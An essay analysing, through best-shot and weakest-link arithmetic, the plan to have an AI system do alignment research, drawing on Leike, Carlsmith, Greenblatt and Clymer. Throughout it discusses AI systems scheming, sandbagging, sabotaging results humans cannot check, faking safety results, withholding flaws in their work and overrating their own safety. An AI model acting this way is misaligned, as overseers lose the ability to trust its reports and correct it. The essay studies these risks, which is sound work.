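# Does a trustworthy AI alignment researcher make alignment a best-shot problem?

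## Best-shot, weakest-link and the plan to let AI solve alignment

Several AI developers and researchers want to hand much of AI safety research to an AI system. They would build one system that people have good reason to trust, give it the research problems that humans have not solved, and use its answers to make later, more powerful systems safe. On a hopeful reading, humans need to get only this one system right, and they can try many times. On a gloomier reading, the plan also fails if the system's research is unsound, if people cannot tell whether it is sound, or if the results arrive after somebody has built something dangerous.

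Economists call a problem best-shot if the best single attempt decides the outcome, so that one success is enough. They call it weakest-link if the worst component decides the outcome, so that one failure is enough to lose. Judging the plan to let AI solve alignment requires working out which kind of problem alignment is, because a breakthrough on one part may settle a best-shot problem but may change very little in a weakest-link one.

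Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check its work. Most of the difficulty arises when they cannot check. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would produce a great deal that no human could check unaided. An AI system is scheming if it strategically pursues a hidden objective, for instance by behaving well during tests and differently afterwards.

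An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets alignment research with little human help. The plan depends above all on the first such system whose work humans rely on for problems they could not solve themselves ("the first system"). The plan's supporters usually expect this system to help align a more capable successor, which then helps align the next one, a process researchers call bootstrapping.

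How much the plan has to achieve depends on what counts as a solution. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets a target between two extremes. At the low extreme, developers would get safe access to one narrow AI capability and then use it to make the world safer. At the high extreme, they would need confidence that their methods hold for AI as intelligent as physics permits. Raising or lowering the target changes how many problems the first system must help to solve.

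### Sum, minimum and maximum

The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the distinction in 1983, in work on public goods. A public good is something that everyone in a community can use once it exists, such as protection from floods. Economists had normally assumed that the amount available to the community was the sum of what its members put in. Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Write *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the members' contributions and *X* for the amount that everyone ends up with:

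- Sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest-link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- Best-shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

His example of a weakest link, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander builds a dyke against the rising sea. Water coming over the lowest dyke floods the whole island, so everyone has only as much protection as the least diligent islander has built. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) traces the term "weakest link" to this example.

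According to Hirshleifer, best-shot cases tend to arise when a community has one overwhelmingly important prize to win and any member's effort might win it. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta's *Top guns may not fire* (2013) gives an example from research, in which firms pool their work in a joint venture. If one member produces a high-quality innovation, the whole venture benefits and the other members' weaker innovations become obsolete. Automated alignment research rests on a similar hope that most of the ideas can be bad as long as one is good enough.

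Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with a city protected by walls. If the city's safety depends on the strength of one wall, and that strength depends on the combined work of all the builders, the sum rule applies. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, the problem is weakest-link. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the problem is best-shot. Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases, and a plan with as many stages as this one may too.

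The rules also shade into one another. In a short correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and attached a weight to each:

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

If every weight is 1, the outcome is the ordinary sum of the contributions. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0, it is the pure weakest link. Putting all the weight on the largest contribution gives best-shot. In cases between the sum and the weakest link, the weights fall as the contributions get larger, so a poor contribution does more damage than a good one can repair but doesn't determine the outcome alone. A stage of the alignment plan could easily be one of these intermediate cases.

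Brooks's sharper objection is that Anarchia is a weakest-link case only if nobody builds inland. If two people each own half the island and one refuses to build, the other can still run a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland boundary. This costs more, since on a square island he needs three lengths of dyke instead of the two for the coast alone, but it protects him from flooding through his neighbour's land.

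The same point applies to AI. A failed component is fatal to a plan only if nobody can work around it. For example, if researchers never learn to read an AI system's internal workings, that alone defeats the plan only if no other evidence can do the same job. To tell which items on a long list of possible failures are weak links, one has to ask whether each has a workaround and what that workaround would require.

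Hirshleifer studied how people's contributions combine and whether people left to themselves would contribute enough. The alignment plan instead combines problems that somebody must solve, or attempts at solving them. His rules of combination still apply, but his conclusions about voluntary giving do not transfer directly, because they depend on people's incentive to shirk, which has no counterpart in research problems.

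Varian's result about the number of agents also roughly carries over to research problems. In his model, where some agents find effort more burdensome than others, adding agents makes a system more reliable if its reliability depends on their total effort and less reliable if it depends on the weakest link. A bigger group is more likely to include somebody who finds effort very burdensome, and in a weakest-link system that person sets the level of effort for everyone. The mechanism is different for research problems, but the direction is the same. A plan gets harder with each extra problem it has to solve and easier with each extra attempt it can make.

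### From contributions to chances of success

Dykes come in many heights, but a research problem is often closer to pass or fail, because the solution either works well enough by the time people need it or doesn't. If each success scores 1 and each failure 0, the weakest-link rule takes the minimum score, which is 1 only if every attempt succeeds. The best-shot rule takes the maximum, which is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds.

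Take the case where all must succeed, and let *p*ᵢ be the chance of solving problem *i*. The chance of solving all *n* problems is the product

*P*(all succeed) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Where one success suffices, it is easiest to begin with failure. If attempt *j* succeeds with chance *q*ⱼ, it fails with chance 1 − *q*ⱼ. The chance that all *m* attempts fail is the product of those numbers, and the chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

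*P*(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₘ)

Both formulas assume independence, meaning that the outcome of one problem or attempt does not change the odds on another.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a plan requires solving five problems, and researchers have a 0.7 chance of solving each. The chance of solving all five is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Suppose another plan allows five attempts, each with a 0.2 chance of success, and needs only one to succeed. Its chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The first plan will probably fail and the second will probably succeed, even though the first plan's researchers are much better at each individual task.

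The table varies the same illustration.

| Illustrative case | Five of them | Ten of them | Five, with one improved | Five that stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary problems, 0.7 each | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.22 (one raised to 0.9) | 0.70 |
| Sufficient attempts, 0.2 each | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 (one raised to 0.4) | 0.20 |

The last column drops the assumption of independence. If one hidden factor decides all five necessary problems, solving one means solving them all, and the odds of success rise to 0.70. The same change lowers the odds for the five attempts, because attempts that always succeed or fail together are no better than a single attempt. Correlation therefore helps a plan that needs every part to work and hurts a plan that relies on many attempts.

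Real cases are likely to fall in between. Suppose five attempts rest on a shared idea that has an even chance of being sound. If the idea is sound, each attempt has a 0.4 chance of success; if it is not, they all fail. Each attempt still has a 0.2 chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops from 0.67 to about 0.46. This matters for automated research because copies of one AI system share their training and may well share their mistakes, so a million ideas from them could be worth far less than a million independent ones.

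However correlated the outcomes are, the chance that every part of a plan succeeds is never higher than the chance that its least likely part does, and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds is never lower than the chance that the most likely one does. A reader who distrusts every number attached to the plan can still use the first limit by looking for the condition that seems least likely to hold.

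A weakest-link problem can also be made up of best-shot problems. Suppose five problems are all necessary, but researchers can make several independent attempts at each, with the same illustrative 0.2 chance of success per attempt. Five attempts per problem give a chance of about 0.14 of solving all five, and fourteen attempts per problem raise it to about 0.80. A plan can therefore solve many necessary problems if it allows enough attempts at each. An automated researcher is supposed to make that many attempts feasible, and this is the strongest support the arithmetic gives the plan.

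But it works only where a second try is possible. Adding a sixth condition with a 0.7 chance of being met and no second try lowers the overall probability from 0.80 to 0.56. More attempts at a problem the researchers have already solved would not raise that figure.

The formula also counts a success that nobody notices. That is harmless in Varian's city, where the highest wall keeps the enemy out even if nobody has measured it. But a correct solution among fourteen proposals does no good until somebody identifies it, and a wrong one that looks better may do harm. One success therefore suffices only if people recognise it and act on it.

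### How the plan developed

The idea is older than the company programmes that made it well known. The online essay *Bootstrapped Alignment* was in circulation by March 2021. Most later discussion starts from *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 post by Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI. He argued that humans may be unable to find a complete solution, and proposed that researchers stop trying to solve the entire problem themselves and build a system aligned well enough to speed up the research. Such a system is now called an alignment MVP, meaning an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Leike did not think it had to be smarter than those experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. He used best-shot reasoning when he asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future model would look like, and then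 the best of a million.

In 2023 OpenAI adopted the proposal and announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to work out how to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, as described in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI dissolved the team well before the four years were up.

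OpenAI kept the ambition after the team ended, though in a changed form. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. By its own measurements, it had already reached an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities.

Building an AI researcher and building an alignment researcher are different goals, even if one system could serve as both. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike wrote that people doing empirical alignment research spend most of their time on the same kind of work as ordinary machine-learning research, so by the time a system contributes much to alignment, AI development may already be automated. He thought this would probably happen with or without an alignment MVP. If he was right, building one takes little extra time, but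 there may be little time to use it.

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a somewhat different strategy. It argues that even if developers cannot solve alignment for early general-purpose AI, they can still catch and fix misalignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The top priority would be to build and test safeguards that let developers change course after they have built, or even deployed, a misaligned model. In the terms used above, this strategy would turn a one-try condition into one that allows several tries, but only to the extent that the safeguards detect failures.

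Critics doubt that extra tries help with the hardest part. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* treats the plan as an admission of defeat, because the companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, expect that they cannot solve it themselves, and propose to rely on a technique that nobody has used. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* argues that if the AI researcher is smarter than the people in charge, and they do not yet know how to align AI, they have no basis for trusting its work. The essay gives a guess of more than 50 per cent for the chance that "we die" if companies carry out bootstrapping as they typically describe it.

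Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how capable the first system would be. The critics imagine a slightly superhuman system, while Leike asked for one that need not surpass the best human experts. He expected people to be able to recognise a good alignment proposal, possibly with help from AI they already trust. If they can't, he argued, they will have the same problem with proposals from humans.

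## Writing down why one success is supposed to be enough

Leike proposed an alignment MVP because a complete solution might be beyond human researchers, and he required fairly little of it. In his 2022 post, he wrote that it would not need to act in the real world or use the open internet. It could also withhold some of what it knew about a topic, as long as it sometimes produced something helpful. He expected checking ideas to be easier than inventing them, because he found it far easier to recognise a promising alignment idea than to think of one. Because the field had more projects than people to pursue them, automation would let an organisation turn money into research by buying computing power.

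Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the argument in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He describes the goal as a model that matches human researchers at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He thinks this is much easier than aligning superintelligence, for two reasons. Researchers will be able to read and understand what a human-level system is doing, because alignment is their own field. And if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, so could a system with human-level ability.

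The second reason does not address the case that worried him in 2022, in which humans could never find the solution. In that case, a system only as capable as humans would have to succeed through speed and numbers, or by helping to build a better researcher than itself.

### Carlsmith's two paths

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), treats these cases separately by comparing two routes to an aligned superintelligence. On the humans-only path, people do all the core research themselves. On the alignment MVP path, they first build an MVP and then use it to help with the rest. His argument runs as follows:

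1. An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence.
2. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could therefore build an alignment MVP.
3. If they could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build it with an MVP's help.
4. So if the humans-only path works, the MVP path works too.
5. The MVP path may also work where the humans-only path does not, because humans may be able to build an MVP but not a superintelligence.

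The opening claim is almost true by definition. An aligned superintelligence would do alignment research at least as well as top experts, so it would count as an MVP. Carlsmith adds that weaker systems could also plausibly do the job, and assumes they are no harder to make safe.

Building an MVP first is only worthwhile, though, if it is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and people dispute that. One could argue that safely automating expert-level research already involves almost all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith is sceptical because he expects superintelligent abilities to bring problems of their own. Some critics also object that any system capable enough to help with alignment research would already be dangerous.

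The claim that humans could still succeed with an MVP's help assumes that the MVP *safely* produces better or more efficient research than humans do. A system that only looks like an MVP may not, and people who rely on it may end up worse off than if they had worked alone. Carlsmith thinks much of the resistance to automated alignment research comes from this worry. On that view, the MVP path can work, but humans must first solve more of alignment than its supporters plan to.

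The final claim is true only if the MVP has something that humans lack. Carlsmith notes that if it is only more efficient than top experts, then so far it offers just a speed-up. That may be enough if humans would have found the answer given another fifty years. If they never would have, the MVP has to be somewhat better than they are, or able to help build something that is.

Carlsmith also expects the MVP path to be faster and more likely to succeed on a given budget, even if both paths are open. Building a helper isn't always efficient (he gives folding laundry as a counterexample), but it makes sense when a task is hard to do alone, the helper would contribute a lot, and building the helper is much easier than doing the task. He thinks alignment plausibly meets these conditions. He also points out that nobody expects humans to build superintelligence directly, since people assume AI will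 gradually take over the work of making AI more capable.

If all the assumptions hold, the argument establishes an inequality:

*P*(the MVP path can work) ≥ *P*(the humans-only path can work)

This is a good reason to prefer the MVP path, but both probabilities could still be low. If the MVP path had a 0.10 chance of success and the alternative 0.05, for example, the MVP path would be better but still a bad bet. Carlsmith allows that neither path may work. In that case, he sees the options as never building superintelligence or looking for some form of enhanced human labour, such as computer emulations of human brains. Automated research could still help by producing evidence that neither path would work.

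The inequality also concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show how likely a particular company is to succeed. A company could have a workable path and still trust the wrong system or run out of time. Whether one success is enough depends on what happens between building a candidate and using its results.

### A test for best-shot problems

Finding the prime factors of a large number is a clear best-shot problem. One correct answer is enough. Anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors together, and a wrong answer wastes only the time spent checking it. So it makes sense to collect a million guesses from any source, including a dishonest one.

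A plan has the same structure only if it meets three requirements:

1. **Sufficiency:** one success is enough.
2. **Recognition:** people can tell a success from a failure.
3. **Harmless failure:** people can discard failed attempts without great harm.

Picking the best of a million alignment ideas, as Leike imagines, easily meets the third requirement as long as the ideas stay on paper, because a bad proposal that nobody adopts does no damage. Developers trying to build the first system can also discard a bad candidate while they are still testing it, but discarding it may no longer help once they have used its research to build and release something more powerful.

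Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with research into making AI more capable. If an AI system doing that research cheats or flatters its users, a training run may fail, and the developers start again. If the same behaviour causes a serious flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe, the developers may get no second attempt, or only one that involves heavy losses.

There is some evidence that developers can find and correct failures in current models. According to *Alignment is not solved*, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and the company dealt with most of this before release. While developing a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made the model much more aware of being tested. The resulting model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode",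 because people can still read and understand what the models produce. These cases therefore support recognition and harmless failure for systems that humans can follow, but are much weaker evidence about systems that humans can't.

A small extension of the best-shot formula measures what is lost when recognition is imperfect and failure is costly. Suppose each attempt to build the first system ends in one of three ways. With chance *g*, developers build a good system and accept it. With chance *b*, they accept a bad one and rely on it, which ends the plan in failure. With chance *r*, they reject the candidate and try again. The three chances add up to 1, and the attempts are independent. The chance of success within *n* attempts is

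*P*(success) = *g* + *rg* + *r*²*g* + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹*g* = *g*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

As the number of attempts grows, this approaches *g* / (*g* + *b*), the share of accepted systems that are good.

| Illustrative case | Five attempts | Twenty attempts | No limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.2, *b* = 0 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| *g* = 0.2, *b* = 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If developers never accept a bad system by mistake, they will eventually succeed if they keep trying, as best-shot reasoning implies. A one-in-twenty chance of accepting a bad system on each attempt hardly matters over five attempts, but it caps the overall chance of success at 0.80, however many attempts they make. To exceed that cap, developers have to get better at telling good candidates from bad ones or produce more good ones per attempt.

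### Five conditions and their product

Even a good first system is only the beginning of the plan. For the plan to succeed, five things have to happen:

1. People rightly trust the first system (*T*).
2. They, or systems they rightly trust, correctly check its research (*C*).
3. They correctly combine the results into a judgement about whether the next system is safe (*J*).
4. Trust passes safely from that system to its successors (*S*).
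5. The solution arrives in time and developers use it (*U*).

The chance of success is then

*P*(success) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*C* | *T*) × *P*(*J* | *T*, *C*) × *P*(*S* | *T*, *C*, *J*) × *P*(*U* | *T*, *C*, *J*, *S*)

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, the second factor is the chance that people correctly check the research, given that they were right to trust the system that did it. The formula requires all five conditions to be necessary, but they don't have to be independent, because each factor takes the earlier successes into account. If a condition has a workaround, its factor should include the chance that the workaround succeeds.

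Carlsmith groups the dangers differently, but his list has a similar structure. He thinks a developer could plausibly fail at any of three things: evaluating the research, dealing with scheming, or providing enough time, data, computing power and staff. A developer who does well on two and fails on the third can still fail overall, which makes this a weakest-link list.

Some of the items allow alternatives. Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with scheming: the systems may turn out not to scheme by default, developers may detect or prevent it, or they may extract safe, expert-level research from a system that is scheming. Any one of these would be enough, though he finds the last quite scary and thinks it would probably require a strong ability to check the research itself. So a condition that the plan must meet can itself be a best-shot problem, because only one method of meeting it has to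 work.

His account also includes failures that occur after developers have a real alignment MVP. They may have too little time to use it, or may not give it enough computing power, money or attention. The automated researchers may make a mistake. Expert-level research may also be insufficient, however much of it they do, even if it leads to somewhat more capable researchers along the way. All of these failures could happen even if developers were right to trust the system, so *P*(*T*) approximates the plan's chance of success only if the other four factors are close to 1.

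### The case that the first success brings the others

Supporters can reply that the other four factors would be close to 1, because a trustworthy and capable system would help meet the remaining conditions. It could explain its research to the people checking it, look for gaps in the safety argument, work on aligning its successors, and help persuade governments and rival companies to allow more time.

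Ryan Greenblatt's essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026) gives the most developed form of this reply. He uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do almost all the work of building safer successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. He hopes the first systems will fall within a "Basin of Good Deference". A system is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure that the systems it creates are more so. It doesn't have to be perfect, since each generation would correct some of the faults of the one before.

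Greenblatt guesses that, after a good start, the chance of managing the risks successfully is above 90 per cent, even with a lead of only about a month. If that is right, the product reduces to roughly

*P*(success) ≈ *P*(good start) × 0.9

The last four conditions would each need a chance of about 0.97, on average, to have a joint chance of 0.9. If the chance of a good start were, say, 0.5, the plan would have about a 0.45 chance of success. Almost all the risk of failure would come from not getting a good start.

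But Greenblatt's "good start" requires a system that isn't scheming and that faithfully pursues people's interests on huge, open-ended tasks they cannot check. The system also needs sound judgement in areas where experience rarely shows who was right, and it must stay aligned as it improves itself through the equivalent of decades of human work. He suggests aiming for a system that matches top human experts in ability and judgement, though he says nobody really knows what level is sufficient.

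Moving requirements into the first condition makes the later ones more likely to hold but the first less likely. As an illustration, suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the first system is not scheming and, if it isn't, a 0.65 chance that everything else goes well. The plan then has a 0.52 chance of success. Now suppose that success also depends on the system having good judgement, and that we move this requirement into the first condition. The chance of meeting that condition might fall to 0.58, while the chance that the rest goes well rises to 0.9. The product is still about 0.52. The system's help makes the plan more likely to succeed only if it fixes something that would otherwise have gone wrong.

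Greenblatt acknowledges much of this uncertainty in his essay for Redwood Research. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he says that how it works is unclear, and he thinks a more plausible worry is that it is very hard to reach. If it does not exist, people could defer to AI on other tasks but not on making further deference safe, and they would need a different long-term plan. For a careful developer with months to spare, he expects scheming to account for most of the remaining risk. On the default course, however, he thinks somewhat more of the risk comes from systems that are insufficiently aligned, wise or competent than from scheming. Ruling out scheming therefore does not guarantee a good start.

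But suppose the basin is real and one good start does settle everything else. Success then depends on a single condition, so the weakest-link and best-shot rules give the same result, because the minimum and maximum of one number are equal. The outcome depends on how many times developers can try to meet that condition and what happens each time they fail.

The plan would be best-shot if developers could build ten candidates, identify a good one and safely discard the others. Developers who can hand over only once, and cannot tell a good candidate from a convincing bad one, face a single gamble. Greenblatt's essay gives limited grounds for expecting the best-shot case. He is very uncertain how developers would estimate the chance that deference will go well. He thinks they would be more likely to recover from deferring to a scheming system if it were relatively weak, but he does not call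 recovery a promising hope.

He is more optimistic about failures that people would certainly notice and that would cause no serious harm. In those cases, people could work in parallel with AI for a while before deciding whether deferring to it was worthwhile. The best-shot reading is therefore most convincing for visible, recoverable failures and least convincing for a system that hides its faults until people depend on it.

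### A weakest-link plan can still be a good plan

The term "weakest-link" describes how a plan's parts combine, not how likely the plan is to work. If each of the five necessary problems in the earlier illustration had a 0.9 chance of being solved instead of 0.7, the plan's overall chance of success would rise from about 0.17 to about 0.59, but it would still be a weakest-link plan.

A plan can have a best-shot structure and still be a bad plan. For example, if five independent attempts each have a 0.02 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is less than 0.10, even if every success is recognized and failures do no harm.

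The structure does help in deciding where to put effort. Suppose four of the five conditions each have a 0.9 chance of being met and the fifth has a 0.3 chance, giving the plan about a 0.20 chance of success. Raising one of the strong conditions to certainty increases that to about 0.22, while raising the weak one from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles it to about 0.39. A breakthrough therefore helps most on the weakest condition, which may not be where research is moving fastest.

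Whether to adopt the plan also depends on the alternatives. Redwood Research's essay says that deferring to AI in a rush carries huge risks and that buying more time for safety work would be much better. Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that if developers are badly rushed and cannot buy time, their best strategy is probably to defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed. A plan with a poor chance of success may still be better than the alternatives, which would justify using it in an emergency but also trying to avoid the emergency in the first place.

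### How much humans hand over

Versions of the plan differ most in what people do once the first system is at work. Carlsmith distinguishes having an alignment MVP from hand-off, the point after which humans no longer play a meaningful part in checking the research. An MVP can be safe partly because people supervise it, and in principle this could remain true of systems well above human level. The automated research could also run continuously while people examine the results and step in when they find a problem, provided they find it in time.

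Keeping humans involved makes failure less harmful, because people can sometimes catch a system they should not have trusted. It also slows the work, which makes the solution less likely to arrive in time. Supervision therefore improves one factor in the product and worsens another, and the best amount of it depends on how much time there is and how much the checkers can understand.

There is a range of arrangements in between. Redwood Research's essay describes partial deference, in which people trust AI on some tasks and keep others for themselves. For instance, humans might keep making the strategic choices until a later system is good enough to take over. Under full deference, people trust AI for everything and cannot reliably contain it if it turns out to be badly misaligned. They therefore have to recognize a trustworthy AI before the hand-over, because failure afterwards is unlikely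 to be harmless.

Greenblatt advises handing over at a relatively low level of ability partly because of this danger. He thinks less capable systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. He also expects systems no cleverer than top human experts to work fast enough, perhaps more than thirty times as fast as people.

In 2025, Josh Clymer, another safety researcher, published an analysis framed much like Carlsmith's but focused on AI that can replace human safety researchers altogether. Clymer calls this "passing the buck" and describes three ways to do it: ask one system to finish the whole job of making superintelligence safe, ask it to build and hand over to a more capable successor, or ask it to advise on whether people should trust it with either task.

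By his standard, passing the buck improves safety if the AI systems are both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. He calls AI systems trustworthy if they will be about as safe during the real work as they appeared to be in tests. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify than capability, which developers can measure by watching the systems work. Human overseers also make mistakes and leak secrets, and they can be corrupted, so he does not assume that keeping them is always safer.

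Clymer's two conditions are weakest-link, since neither ability nor good intentions can make up for a lack of the other. He offers several kinds of support for the trust condition, including evidence that the systems are aligned, mutual policing among AI systems, and incentives to behave well. Developers could combine these as layers of defence, so a failure in one need not be fatal. He would much rather rely on alignment than on mutual policing, which he regards as brittle.

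Under a comparative standard, handing over to AI can be the right choice even if the plan will probably fail. For example, if human-led work had a 0.2 chance of success and AI-led work had a 0.3 chance, handing over would be the better choice despite a 0.7 chance of failure. Clymer says he is comparing the options, not estimating the overall level of risk.

He also doubts that there will be a clear moment of handover. In his example, AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day while a human still has to approve each deployment. The human cannot keep up, and would not know if the agents were faking their safety results. A company in this position has handed over the work without deciding to, even if it describes its plan as AI research under human supervision.

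## Deciding what the first system must be able to do

A developer can avoid handing over alignment research without deciding to by writing down in advance what its first system must be able to do and what people would have to take on trust. Ability and trustworthiness are separate requirements, as in Clymer's analysis.

### The research the system has to do

Alignment research includes tasks that vary widely in difficulty, and AI systems already do some of them. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists the work that Anthropic's Claude models took over during 2025. At the start of the year, people wrote most of the research code by hand, and by the end Claude was writing almost all of it. Claude also ran standard procedures mostly by itself, did most of the transcript reading, and audited other models for misalignment. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give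 up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* places work of this kind at the first of four levels of automation that the researchers Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton describe. At that level, people write the procedures and AI partly automates many separate tasks. Some researchers think they may soon have to automate everything from the first idea to the finished experiment.

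They have a reason to go that far, because whatever people go on doing by hand limits the speed of the whole. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it instantly. The rest still takes people as long as before, so the research can speed up by at most

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p*)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, automating 90 per cent of the work makes research at most ten times faster. For research to become thirty times faster, people can keep only about 3 per cent of the work.

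Leike is not very worried about this limit. He expects research taste, the judgement of which questions and results are interesting, to be the hardest part to automate, and he says it takes up only a very small fraction of his team's time. So people could keep making these judgements and still work much faster. But the judgements can account for much of the value of the research even if they take little time, since a badly chosen question wastes all the work that follows. And if people make all the difficult judgements, the system is just a fast assistant, which may not be enough for problems they could not solve themselves.

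Giving those judgements to AI is harder. Leike classes automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. He says Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025, despite concentrating on them for much of the year. As workarounds, he suggests training models on examples of good taste, letting them try a great many things and filtering the findings, or having them replicate the most interesting results many times.

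A reader commenting on Leike's post objects that all of these assume developers know where the fuzzy judgements are. A model writing a large program makes dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so developers who hand over the routine work also hand over some of the judgement.

A developer also has to decide how good the system must be. An alignment MVP has to match top human experts across the whole field, but Carlsmith would start with a system that is expert only at research that experiments can test. Developers could then use it to help automate the rest. A plan that uses "an automated alignment researcher" to mean either system doesn't specify how capable the first one must be.

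### What people would have to take on trust

People relying on the system's research would be trusting that it is not scheming, that it is giving full effort, and that it reports its uncertainty accurately. It could fail at any one of these without failing at the other two.

An AI system can report its work inaccurately without any bad intent. According to Transformer, users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not mentioned but identified immediately when asked. Greenblatt argues that training discourages models from pointing out flaws in their own work because doing so would reduce their reward. The article also describes research in which language models rated their own actions as safer and more correct than they were. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the models believe these ratings when they give them. If so, such a system would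 pass even a perfect test for scheming, and its research could still mislead people.

Effort is harder to judge, because checking can reveal bad work but not good work that the system left undone. Carlsmith notes that even when people can tell good research from bad, a scheming system could sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. He adds that a system with no hidden aims may also perform below its ability. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback.

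The less people can check an AI's work, the more they need to trust it. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer reviewing an employee's code. The review may catch honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has hidden. It can still be adequate if the employer has other good reasons to think the employee is not hiding any.

A simple model, with illustrative numbers, shows how fast the requirement grows. Suppose 1,000 research results go into the design of the next system, and one serious error in any of them would ruin it. People catch every error in the results they can check. They cannot check a share *u*, and each of those results has a chance *e* of containing a serious error, independently of the others. Then

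*P*(no serious error gets through) = (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰⁰ᵘ

The table gives the highest error rate that keeps this probability at 0.9.

| Share of results nobody can check | Number of results | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10 | 1 in 95 |
| 10 per cent | 100 | 1 in 950 |
| 50 per cent | 500 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 100 per cent | 1,000 | 1 in 9,500 |

A system that does ten times as much unchecked work needs an error rate about ten times lower. A very good human researcher might meet the standard in the top row, but it is hard to imagine anyone meeting the one in the bottom row.

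The model covers only honest errors. A scheming system that knew which results people could not check would sabotage those, and sabotaging a single one might be enough. Checking 99 per cent of the work instead of 90 per cent greatly reduces the threat from honest errors, but it may do little against a system that chooses where to cheat, so a developer needs separate evidence about scheming even if people will check nearly everything.

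### The circularity objection

The need for trust gives rise to an obvious objection:

1. People should not rely on a system's alignment research unless the system is itself aligned.
2. To make a system aligned, and to know that it is, people need a solution to alignment.
3. They want the system because they do not have a solution to alignment.
4. So they cannot build the system until they no longer need it.

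*OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a commentary on the company's 2023 announcement, praises the commitment of people and computing power but raises a related doubt about how the plan would make the hard parts of the problem easier.

The standard reply is that "alignment" means different things in steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is about a system roughly as good as human experts, and step 3 is about superintelligence. Suppose, as a simplification, that ability lies on a single scale, and mark two points on it:

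- *K* is the most capable system that people can make trustworthy with the methods they have.
- *R* is the least capable system that can do the research they need.

If *R* is no higher than *K*, the plan is not circular. People build a system at *R*, its research raises *K*, and bootstrapping can proceed in small steps. If *R* is higher than *K*, the objection is correct and the plan cannot start. The four-step argument does not show which is the case.

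Carlsmith thinks people may not need major theoretical advances in alignment to build an AI that can make them, just as they would not need to do a great deal of physics to build an AI that does physics. He is cautiously optimistic that more experimental research of the present kind will be enough. If it is not, and people need a lot of AI help to build the first system, he accepts that the help must come from a weaker AI, or the plan really would be circular.

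The comparison with physics works better for capability than for trust. Physicists can test an AI's theory by experiment even if they know nothing about the AI's goals. Alignment researchers will not always have such a test, so they need to know more about the system that did the work.

Some evidence suggests that *K* has been rising. Anthropic audits its models by having one AI try to draw another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was far more aligned by this measure than the models released that May, and that Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Leike calls the measure very imperfect. He expects the first automated researcher to emerge from many small improvements to existing models, which would let safeguards improve at the same pace.

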